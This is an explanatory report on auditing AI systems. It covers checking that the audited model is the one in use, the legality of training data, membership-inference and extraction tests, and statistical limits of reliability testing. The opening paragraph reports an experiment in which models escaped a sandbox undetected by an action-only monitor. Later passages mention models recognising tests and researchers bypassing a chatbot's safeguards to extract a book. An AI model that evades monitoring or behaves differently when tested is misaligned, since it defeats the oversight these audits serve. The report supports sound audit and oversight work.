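Records are harder to interpret when the system is an AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself. In one AISI experiment, models tried to escape a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do, while a monitoring program checked their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure comes from tests of a pre-release version without its safeguards in the most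 weakly protected sandbox, and it excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complicated actions. Even a complete log of actions may not be enough for an auditor to spot what an agent did wrong.

### Comparing the audited system with the one in use

An auditor who has some answers from real use can test whether they come from the same model as the answers given for the audit. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the auditor can resubmit inputs from the log of real use and compare the answers. A single mismatch proves that the system tested differs in some way from the system in use, though the cause may be an innocent update.

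An auditor needs many comparisons to detect a small manipulation. South's supplier passed the audit by reversing ten of 2,000 answers. If the auditor could compare 200 of those answers, chosen at random, with the answers for the same people in real use, the chance of finding at least one reversal would be about 65%. An auditor who suspected how the supplier had cheated could check only the single parents whom the audited system had not flagged. There would be 930 of them, including all ten reversed cases, and checking 200 at random would raise the chance to 91%.

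Language models can give different answers to the same question, so one mismatch doesn't show that the audited version differs from the one in use. The auditor has to ask repeatedly and compare how often each answer comes up. If the audited version answers "yes" 70% of the time and the version in use 60%, the auditor needs about 350 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Combining many different questions can make the test more sensitive. But if the supplier recognises the questions in both versions, it can give matching answers, and the test will miss the difference. A cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint that binds the supplier to one model, would address the substitution of one model for another more directly.

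An auditor with no answers from real use can still check whether the audited answers are correct. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* proposes combining queries with cases whose correct answers the auditor already knows. This supports only the weaker assumption that the answers come from a model somebody might plausibly use. If South's true gap were 23 points, the supplier would have to reverse 200 of the 2,000 answers to reduce it to three. If those answers had been correct, accuracy would fall by ten percentage points, which should alarm an auditor who knows roughly how accurate such models are. Reversing ten answers would lower accuracy by at most half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. And if the model had been wrongly flagging honest single parents, reversing those answers would make it look more accurate.

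### Penalties for false answers

A legal penalty gives the supplier a reason not to cheat, although it still could. The size of the penalty needed depends on the chance of detection. If a supplier could win a €2 million contract by faking the answers and had a 10% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed €20 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. With the 65% chance from the random check above, a fine of about €3.1 million would be enough. Penalties therefore work best when combined with sampling and unannounced queries, which raise the chance of detection.

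If penalties cut the share of suppliers of unfair systems who fake their answers from one in ten to one in a hundred, the auditor's maximum confidence in the earlier example would rise from 91% to 99%. But the auditor has to estimate that share from something other than the answers, such as past enforcement cases.

The law or the contract has to require notice of each change to the model, because a rule against false answers does not cover a supplier that answers honestly and updates the model a month later. A fine also does not prevent a language model from recognising a test, but a regulator could require the supplier to measure how much recognition changes the model's behaviour and penalise the supplier for hiding the result.

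## Legitimate training data: records, disclosure and tests

An auditor who is certain that the tested model is the one in use still can't conclude that the supplier had a right to its training data. That right depends on what data the supplier used, how it obtained them, on what legal basis and for what purpose. A satisfactory answer on one of these points does not guarantee a satisfactory answer on the others. UWV, the Dutch benefits agency, collected the website data for its fraud algorithm itself but had no legal ground for doing so. A hospital may lawfully collect scans to treat its patients but have no permission to give those scans to a company that trains diagnostic software.

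### Two companies with the same model

Suppose two companies each train a language model on the same 100,000 books. One has a licence from every publisher, and the other downloaded the same files from a pirate site. They use the same code, process the files in the same order, start from the same random numbers and run on hardware that does the arithmetic identically. The two models will have identical parameters, because the training program receives the text of the books but no information about the licences.

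Any test of a model, whether it queries the model or reads its internals, is a calculation on those parameters, so it must give the same result for both companies. Therefore no examination of the model can verify that the licences exist, even with better tools. The same reasoning applies to the legal basis and the purpose, but not to what data a company used, because different books would normally produce different parameters.

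The argument also assumes that the files are identical. A pirated copy may carry the site's stamp on every page or scanning errors specific to that copy, and a model that reproduces these would reveal the source of the text. But suppliers often remove such text before training.

### Records of origin, permission and purpose

An oversight body therefore needs records. The most useful is a provenance log, which lists where each dataset came from, who collected it and when, what terms applied at the time, and which training runs used it. Licences and consent forms are evidence of the legal basis for using the data, and an impact assessment should state the purpose.

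It is better for an auditor to start from the training data than from the supplier's licences, because matching licences to data will never reveal the files that have no licence. If the auditor draws 300 of two million documents at random and the supplier produces a valid licence for each, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the documents, or 20,000, lack one. This result covers only the dataset that the supplier handed over, which may not be the one it trained on, though a cryptographic proof could in principle show that the two are the same.

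Missing records matter more under European privacy law than in an ordinary process audit, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to demonstrate that it complies. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies this duty to developers who claim that nobody can extract personal data from their model. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it can find a breach of the duty without proving that the model leaks personal data. The developer's records should ideally include any impact assessment, the data protection officer's advice, and the measures taken for each source of training data, with the relevant web addresses.

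Many developers collect text by scraping, or automatically copying web pages. They often rely on a legal basis called legitimate interest, which does not require consent. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) sets out its three conditions. The developer must pursue a legitimate interest, must need the personal data for it, and must not override the interests or rights of the people concerned. The third condition requires a judgement that records can inform but not settle. An auditor can check, for instance, whether the developer skipped websites that clearly objected to scraping. The draft recommends putting a date on scraped data to keep them accurate, and those dates would also help an auditor establish whether an objection was already in place when the data were scraped.

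The draft covers private organisations that scrape data or reuse a dataset others have scraped. It does not cover an organisation's own records, so it offers little guidance on a benefits score trained on past cases, although the GDPR still applies.

Developers often rely on legitimate interest as the legal basis for processing personal data for AI, but this use has been legally disputed. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed to seek a new GDPR article that would expressly allow it, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Even if the article passes, auditors will still have to find out what data a developer collected and from where.

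### What developers publish

Most people whose work or personal data may be in a training set can't inspect a provenance log. The EU and California now require developers to publish a summary instead.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content used for training. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. All providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission describes as a minimum. The form covers public and private datasets, scraped text, users' data and synthetic data, and how the provider dealt with copyright and illegal content.

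In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only four public summaries of training content, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They also found a similar document from Microsoft that was not labelled as a summary. They graded all five documents for transparency, meaning clear and complete information, and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights.

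| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
| Bria AI, Bria 3.2 | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| SpeakLeash, Bielik v3 | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

When asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft answered in its document that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", without saying yes or no.

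The grades measure how well a provider filled in the form. The assessors worked from the published documents and did not compare them with the training data, so a provider that invented a neat list of sources could have earned an A. Bria states that it trained only on licensed data, but Blankvoort and colleagues note that the form requires relatively little disclosure about such data. A reader would need the licences themselves to check Bria's claim.

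A summary may also omit the data used to train the base model. SpeakLeash built Bielik by further training a Mistral model, and Mistral had published no summary. A public agency that buys a specialised chatbot could therefore receive a good account of the last stage of training but no information about the data used to train the base model.

The search took place before anybody enforced the duty. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). More providers may have published since, but publication alone would not show that anyone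 had checked the contents.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level" summary covering 12 categories of information, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether the developer bought or licensed them. *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (Crowell & Moring, 2025) notes that the law does not define "high-level" or provide a compliance mechanism. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published summaries by the deadline, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. OpenAI's was short and touched on each category, while Anthropic's was more structured (Goodwin, 2026). Neither gave details of individual datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). A novelist who reads that a developer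 used some licensed and some publicly available text cannot tell whether her book was included.

xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued to block the law. Sokhansanj explains its two constitutional arguments, that the law compels the company to give up trade secrets and that it forces the company to speak. The case went to an appeals court, and the CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by a group that follows the case, expected a ruling in 2026. If xAI's trade-secret argument succeeds, other developers could use it against more demanding disclosure laws.

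### What a court found out about Anthropic's books

A lawsuit can reveal much more than a published summary does. In August 2024, three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books. During discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, they obtained internal messages, testimony and catalogues of the company's files. *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), issued in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, describes how the company got the books.

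In early 2021, a cofounder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. That June he took at least five million copies from the pirate library LibGen, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million more from another pirate library. Starting in 2024, it also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. File names and catalogues of titles and authors made it possible to look up individual works. An expert counted 22 pirated copies of six of the authors' nine books.

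Anthropic had also bought and scanned all nine, so it held both pirated and purchased copies of those six titles. It trained models on selections from both kinds of source. If one of its models could recite a page of *The Feather Thief*, no one could tell from the page alone which copy it came from. Engineers had removed headers, footers and page numbers before training, which would have erased some of the differences between copies.

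The judge ruled that fair use, an exception in American copyright law, covered training on the books and scanning the purchased ones, but not keeping pirated copies in a permanent library. The breach therefore lay in how Anthropic had obtained and kept the files. It included books that were never used to train a model, which no test of a model could have detected. Tests of the chatbot might also have missed the pirated books that were used in training, because software filtered its outputs and the authors did not allege that it had given users copies of their work.

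The court learned less about what Anthropic trained on. The company had produced a spreadsheet showing the mix of data behind various models, but it took the spreadsheet back in April 2025, and the two sides were still disputing this when the judge ruled that June. Because Anthropic had asked for a ruling without a trial, it had to support its own case, and the judge counted the gaps in the record against it. He also assumed, without deciding, that the models had memorised the books. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, criticised him for ruling before discovery was complete, especially on harm to the value of the authors' works. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

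### When the training was unlawful

If a regulator finds that a developer had no right to use personal data, it also has to decide what happens to the finished model. Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB about this in 2024. Under Opinion 28/2024, an authority can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order the erasure of the unlawfully processed data. If erasing part of a dataset is impossible, the authority may order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. It can consider whether retraining would fix the problem.

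The consequences for later use depend on whether the model is anonymous. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance that someone could obtain personal data about the people in the training set, either by examining the model directly or by querying it, is insignificant. The test covers all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

If the model is not anonymous and its developer keeps using it, the authority decides case by case how far the original infringement affects that use. If another organisation uses the model, such as a public agency that has bought a chatbot, the authority should look at whether the buyer appropriately assessed how the supplier had trained it. The buyer should consider where the data came from, whether they originated in a data breach, and whether a court or regulator had already found an infringement. The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk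 systems to declare that they comply with EU privacy law, but the EDPB does not treat that declaration as conclusive. An agency like the Dutch passport-photograph office, which could not check its supplier's algorithm, would struggle to do much more than ask for the declaration.

If the developer trained the model unlawfully but then anonymised it, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the original breach should not affect its later operation. An authority can still punish that breach. An agency that enters citizens' data into the model must still comply with the GDPR for those data.

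This gives developers a reason to make models that reveal little about their training data. Such models are less likely to leak personal data, but they also make it harder for outsiders to discover whose data are in the training set. According to the EDPB, passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only.

The opinion remains useful guidance, but parts of it may change. The EDPB consulted until 30 October 2026 on its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which could alter how authorities decide whether a model is anonymous. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments' position on the GDPR keeps the regulation's definition of personal data, so whether a model is anonymous would remain important. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in *DPC statement on AI agents,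 other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that it had been in contact with several global technology companies about AI agents and related model training.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

An auditor who doesn't trust a supplier's records can try to find out from the model what data it trained on. Membership inference tests whether a particular text or record was in the training data. It relies on models' tendency to predict text they have trained on better than other text.

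A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To test a passage of n tokens, the auditor enters it and calculates the loss,

loss = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ),

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token of the real passage, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. The better the model predicts the passage, the lower the loss. The auditor classifies the passage as training data if the loss is below a chosen threshold. Since a nursery rhyme is easy for almost any model to predict, stronger tests compare the loss with that of reference models, some trained with the passage and some without it. The auditor needs the token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

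A membership test's false positive rate is the share of unused texts it wrongly flags as training data, and its detection rate is the share of training texts it correctly flags. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri and colleagues (2017) tested small models that had been trained on 10,000 shopping records using Google's and Amazon's services. The membership test's median accuracy was 94% for the Google model and 74% for the Amazon model, where guessing would give 50%. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini and colleagues (2022) objected to judging tests by average accuracy, because a test is of little use for accusing anyone unless its false positive rate is very low.

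Large language models proved much harder to test. They are trained on enormous amounts of text, most of it only a few times. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that existing tests barely beat guessing in most settings. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) reported on a test that took far more computation because it involved training many reference models of up to a billion parameters. The test beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

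If the scores of training texts and other texts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.7 means a test with a 1% false positive rate detects only about 6% of training texts. An auditor who was 50% confident that a supplier had used a text would be about 86% confident after a positive result. But if the true false positive rate were 6%, equal to the detection rate, a positive result would leave the auditor's confidence at 50%.

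### The missing comparison group

To know the false positive rate, the auditor needs comparable texts that were certainly not in the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that ordinary membership tests fail for this reason. An accuser has to show that the test would rarely flag the text if the supplier had not used it, but doesn't know what else was in the training set and can't afford to retrain a large model without the text to check.

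Texts published after the supplier finished training make a poor comparison set for a membership test. They mention different people and events, and the model may find them harder to predict for that reason alone. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. They sorted the texts in several published test sets by features such as dates and vocabulary, without consulting a model, and identified the training texts better than the membership tests did. The high scores reported on those sets were therefore weak evidence that the tests had detected training.

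Testing more texts can make a false accusation look stronger. Suppose a newspaper tests 1,000 articles that a supplier never used, and assumes the test has a false positive rate of 1%. It will expect about ten flags. If the real rate is 2%, because the articles are slightly more predictable than the comparison texts, it will get about 20. If the assumed rate were right, the chance of 20 or more flags would be below 1%, so the newspaper would be very confident that the supplier had used its articles.

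Some owners have a good comparison group. A publisher, for example, may have unpublished drafts by the same authors, from the same years and on the same subjects. Dataset inference compares a whole collection with such a group. The auditor calculates several membership scores for every text in both groups and uses some of the texts to learn which combination of scores best separates them. The auditor then applies that combination to the remaining texts and tests whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce. Many weak signals can add up this way. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini and colleagues (2024) tried the method on models whose training data were public. They correctly distinguished training text from held-back text at a significance threshold of 0.1, with no false positives. That threshold is loose for a court, since it would allow a false alarm in one test out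 of ten.

Owners without drafts could generate a comparison group. In *Unlocking Post-Hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a text generator to imitate the owner's writing, then corrected for the remaining difference between real and artificial text. They reported detecting real training sets with high confidence and a low false-positive rate. This partly answers the objection, but the result depends on the correction. An auditor should at least check that a program with no access to the model can't tell the real text from the artificial text.

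A supplier could also provide the comparison group, because developers usually hold back some data at random to measure progress. A random split is ideal for the statistics, but the auditor would have to trust the supplier's account of which texts it held back, which is close to what the test was supposed to check.

### Getting the text back out

Zhang and colleagues do accept extraction as sound evidence that a model was trained on a passage. The auditor enters the beginning of the passage and compares the model's continuation with the original. If the next 50 tokens match exactly, the auditor doesn't need a comparison group to rule out coincidence. Even if a fluent model had a 50% chance of guessing each token correctly, it would produce all 50 less than once in a quadrillion attempts.

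In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2021) examined 1,800 suspicious outputs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and confirmed that 604 were memorised training text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr and colleagues (2023) recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries.

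Cooper and colleagues have since recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B by prompting it with a few words of the book (*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, 2025). In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues tested commercial services with the same novel. They recovered about 96% of it almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. Without bypassing safeguards, they recovered 77% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from xAI's Grok 3. They recovered 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue.

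A match proves that the text reached the model, but not how. Fans may have posted a book's chapters online, and a famous speech appears on thousands of web pages. If a chatbot can search the web, the auditor must also check that it didn't look the passage up. An extracted book still counts against a supplier whose records contain no lawful source for it.

### Planted marker texts

An owner who plans ahead can create a comparison group with known error rates. The owner generates 1,000 random strings of characters, picks one at random, publishes it inside the text and keeps the other 999 secret. When a supplier releases a model, the owner calculates the model's loss on all 1,000 strings. If the supplier never used the text, the published string is no more likely than any other to have the lowest loss, so the chance that it does is 1 in 1,000. The method requires no assumption about the rest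 of the training data, which is why Zhang and colleagues accept it too.

Getting the model to memorize the marker is difficult. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) reliably detected random strings that already occurred at least 90 times in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus and colleagues (2024) planted made-up sentences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They could not detect medium-length sentences repeated 100 times, but they reached an AUC of 0.75 for longer ones repeated 1,000 times.

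Developers often delete repeated text before training, which would remove many of these markers. An owner can vary each copy slightly to avoid this. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* that models also memorise from near-duplicates. A supplier can still filter out markers made of random characters, but natural-looking sentences are harder to find.

Markers can also provide evidence about how a supplier obtained a text. A publisher could put a different marker in each customer's copy. If a model has memorized the marker from a library's copy, the developer must have trained on text from that copy, obtained either directly or through somebody who passed it on. This is consistent with the example of the two companies, because their files would no longer be identical. A public agency could also mark data that it gives a supplier for running a service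 but not for training. Detecting the marker in a model would then be strong evidence that someone had used the data for training, provided that the agency had not released the marker anywhere else.

### Why a negative result does not prove absence

If a test rarely detects training data, a negative result is only weak evidence that the supplier did not use a text. The test with a 6% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate returns a negative result for 94% of the texts that a supplier used and 99% of those that it did not. An auditor who was 50% confident that the supplier had used a text would still be about 49% confident after a negative result.

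Testing a whole collection helps only if the supplier used much of it. If the newspaper's false positive rate really is 1%, it should expect about ten flags among its 1,000 articles if the supplier used none of them, 12 or 13 if it used 50, and 60 if it used them all. Chance alone often moves the count by three or more, so the newspaper could not tell whether the supplier had used 50 articles or none.

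In the marker experiment, Meeus and colleagues put the 100 repetitions into the training data themselves, and the test still found no trace of them. Extraction can fail for other reasons, such as a filter that blocks long quotations. Cooper and colleagues found that most of the models they tested had not memorised most of the books, so an auditor should usually expect to be unable to extract a book even if the supplier trained on it.

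Small models retain even less. OxRec has at most a few dozen numbers estimated from Swedish data on 37,100 people. Leaving out one person would hardly have changed any of them, so a membership test would do little better than guessing who was in the sample. Many of the scores that public agencies use are similarly simple, so an oversight body has to rely on the development records to learn whose data went into them.

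## Reliable outputs: what testing can bound

Reliability is the rate of acceptable outputs on the cases that arise in use. It needs separate evidence because a system trained entirely on licensed documents can still give wrong answers. To measure reliability, an auditor has to state which cases count and what makes an output acceptable.

### The cases and the standard

The choice of test cases can decide the result. In 2025, Canadian auditors placed 167 test calls to the country's tax agency, according to *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2025). The agency's human staff were accurate 17% of the time on the 50 calls with general questions about individual taxes. The agency replied in *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (Canada Revenue Agency, 2025) that general enquiries make up only about 20% of its calls and are harder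 than others. The 17% is a fair measure of accuracy on that kind of call, but not of the whole service.

Measured reliability depends just as much on which problems make an answer unacceptable. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* describes a study in which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists judge more than 3,000 answers from four AI assistants to questions about the news. The journalists found some problem in 81% of answers and a significant one in 45%, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reports major factual errors in 20%. The assistants' reliability was therefore 19% if any problem makes an answer unacceptable, 55% if only significant problems do, and 80% if only major factual errors do.

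A system's average accuracy on a test depends on the mix of cases in the test set. Suppose a system gets 99% of simple cases right and 70% of complicated ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, its average accuracy is 84.5%. If nine in ten real cases are simple, it gets about 96% right in use.

Robustness is how well a system works when inputs get worse or more unusual, such as scanned pages or strong accents. Consistency means giving the same answer to the same question. A consistent system can still be unreliable, as the probation service's software was when it swapped OxRec's formulas in the same way every time.

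People who use a system repeatedly need it to be right consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks were grouped in families of four. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Much of this drop is to be expected, since four independent answers that each have a 97% chance of being right will all be right only about 89% of the time.

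### What a run without failures allows

Suppose a system passes all n of an auditor's tests. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

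p ≈ 3/n.

With any higher failure rate, a test run with no failures would happen less than one time in 20. The same calculation gave the 1% limit for 300 matching OxRec results.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. The Dutch probation service calculates risk scores in about 44,000 cases a year. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a system with that workload would fail about 44 times a year on average. The auditor can't tell from the 3,000 tests whether the system would fail that often or never.

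| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a year in 44,000 cases, at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 440 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 44 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4.4 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.44 |

An auditor needs 300,000 tests without a failure to show that a failure happens at most once in 100,000 cases. At two minutes each, the tests would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work. If one of n tests fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.74/n, so the auditor needs about 474,000 tests to reach the same bound.

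Auditors can find failures faster by choosing cases that are likely to cause trouble. However, the share of these cases that fail is not the failure rate in use, and a 3/n limit calculated from them does not apply to ordinary cases.

### Two recordings for twenty medical scribes

Public bodies often buy systems after far fewer tests. In Ontario, doctors can choose among 20 approved AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the medical notes. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the province's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, tested them by giving all the suppliers the same two simulated recordings. Medical professionals then compared the resulting notes with what the doctor and patient had said.

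Twelve of the 20 approved systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine fabricated information, such as "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

These percentages are shares of systems, not of notes, so they don't mean that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. One failure in two tests is compatible with any failure rate from about 1% to 99%, and a system that passed both tests could still fail in up to 78% of similar consultations. The test was too small to rank the suppliers, but it revealed serious errors before anyone bought the systems. Supply Ontario approved them anyway, because the accuracy of the notes made up only 4% of the score and a supplier could score zero for it and still qualify.

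Doctors are supposed to review the notes, so the reliability of the whole system also depends on how many errors they catch. If a scribe named the wrong drug in 2% of notes and doctors corrected four out of five of these errors, 0.4% of the final notes would still name the wrong drug. The Ontario test measured neither rate, and doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had checked the notes.

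### Test cases unlike the real ones

The 3/n limit depends on the auditor drawing test cases at random from the kind of cases the system will handle. Ontario is also introducing a service that checks people's identity online using live video of their face. The supplier tested the technology in 2022 on 214 people, a group its own report described as too small and not diverse enough. A second test, of the defence against faked faces, included only people aged 18–30 and 51–70.

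Even if the 214 people had been a random sample of Ontarians and the system had recognised all of them, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 1.4%. For a minority that made up 5% of the sample, or about 11 people, the limit would be about 24%. The second test set no limit for people aged 31 to 50. The ministry responded that it had since planned tests with diverse users and offered people the option of going in person.

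Test questions can also be better written than real ones. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that people without a lawyer may get more invented answers from chatbots than benchmarks indicate, because their questions use everyday words and may start from a popular misconception about the law. The paper presents this as a plausible assumption, without measurements. An auditor could test it with questions collected from a legal advice centre.

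A model may have seen the test questions during training. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular public test. Several families of models scored up to about eight percentage points lower on the new problems, though the strongest models showed little difference. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions word for word tended to have larger drops in score, which suggests that they had partly memorised the test.

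Leaked questions reduce the number of informative tests. If a model had memorised the answers to 2,400 of an auditor's 3,000 questions, only the other 600 would be informative, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.5%, or 220 failures a year instead of 44. Auditors can write new questions and keep them secret, but a supplier that runs the model on its own servers sees every question it receives. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in private benchmarks. Even if the questions stay secret, a model may recognise a test from the way it is written.

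### Tests that repeat each other

In the formula, each test counts as new evidence. Suppose an auditor writes 300 cases and rewords each of them ten times. If the model always passes all ten versions of a case or fails all ten, the 3,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 300, and the limit is 1%.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff graded repeated answers to 22 questions. Daily answers to those 22 would come to 1,540 per chatbot. These repeated answers are useful for measuring consistency, which Full Fact scores separately from factual accuracy. But even if a chatbot answered all 22 questions correctly every time, and the questions were a random sample, it could still get up to about 13% of similar questions wrong.

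Independence also fails if the supplier can choose which attempt to submit. Ontario's scribe suppliers produced their notes offline rather than in a live demonstration. A scribe that fails on half its attempts has a 97% chance of producing at least one good note in five attempts. The suppliers signed statements that they had not edited the notes, and the auditor general describes repeated attempts as a risk but does not say they happened.

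### When the right answer is unknown

An auditor can count failures only by comparing outputs with a reference, and the reference may be wrong. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) examined 400 answers by four commercial language models to questions about Ukrainian law. A program looked up each cited statute in a database of citations from court decisions. With an early version of the database, which covered about 33,000 decisions, 15–21% of the citations appeared to be invented. The figure for the same answers fell to 0.1–1.1% with a version built ten weeks later, which covered 58 million decisions.

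All 54 citations that the early database had flagged were real. The larger database flagged four. Two cited articles numbered beyond the end of the legal code, one was real, and Ovcharov could not establish whether the fourth was invented or had been repealed. An auditor with only the early database would have blamed the models for gaps in the reference data.

Sometimes a decision prevents the outcome that would show whether it was right. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied pretrial release decisions by New York City judges, who released roughly three quarters of defendants. Nobody can observe whether the rest would have failed to appear in court, because they were in jail.

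Suppose judges release 750 of 1,000 defendants, and 110 of those fail to appear. If judges had released everyone, between 110 and 360 defendants could have failed to appear, or 11% to 36%. A score that rated all 250 jailed defendants as high-risk might have been right about all of them or none. More records of the same kind won't narrow this range. Kleinberg and colleagues partly overcame the problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, who released some people the strict judges would have jailed.

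The Dutch probation service has a similar problem when the treatment it recommends prevents an offence. Fraud scores are easier to check, because an agency can investigate a random sample of people regardless of their scores, and an investigation normally reveals past conduct without changing it.

### When the model or the world changes

A limit established by testing applies only to the version the auditor tested. The Canadian auditors asked the tax agency's chatbot, Charlie, six questions, and it answered two correctly. Other public AI tools answered five of the six correctly. With so few questions, the 95% confidence intervals for accuracy run from 4% to 78% for Charlie and from 36% to almost 100% for the others, so the comparison is only suggestive.

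Charlie takes its answers from prepared scripts, according to CFJC Today, and the agency was also piloting a generative chatbot, which composes new answers. The agency told the auditors that from November 2025 the generative version would cover more topics. Charlie's score can't be used to judge that version, which could be much better or could make errors that a scripted chatbot can't.

A newer version isn't necessarily more reliable. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024. In Ontario, the consultant Will Falk objected that the scribe tests were several years old and that better systems had since appeared (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). He may be right that the newer systems are better, but buyers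 need new tests to confirm it.

Even an unchanged model can become less reliable when the facts change. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) gives the example of a legal tool whose answers become outdated after a legislature amends a statute or a court overrules a case. Full Fact found that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current.

### Why language models are harder to grade

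OxRec returns a number that an auditor can compare with a formula. A language model may return ten pages of legal argument, and judging whether they are acceptable takes expertise. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that for a legal claim to be reliable, the case it cites must not only exist but also support the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and court.

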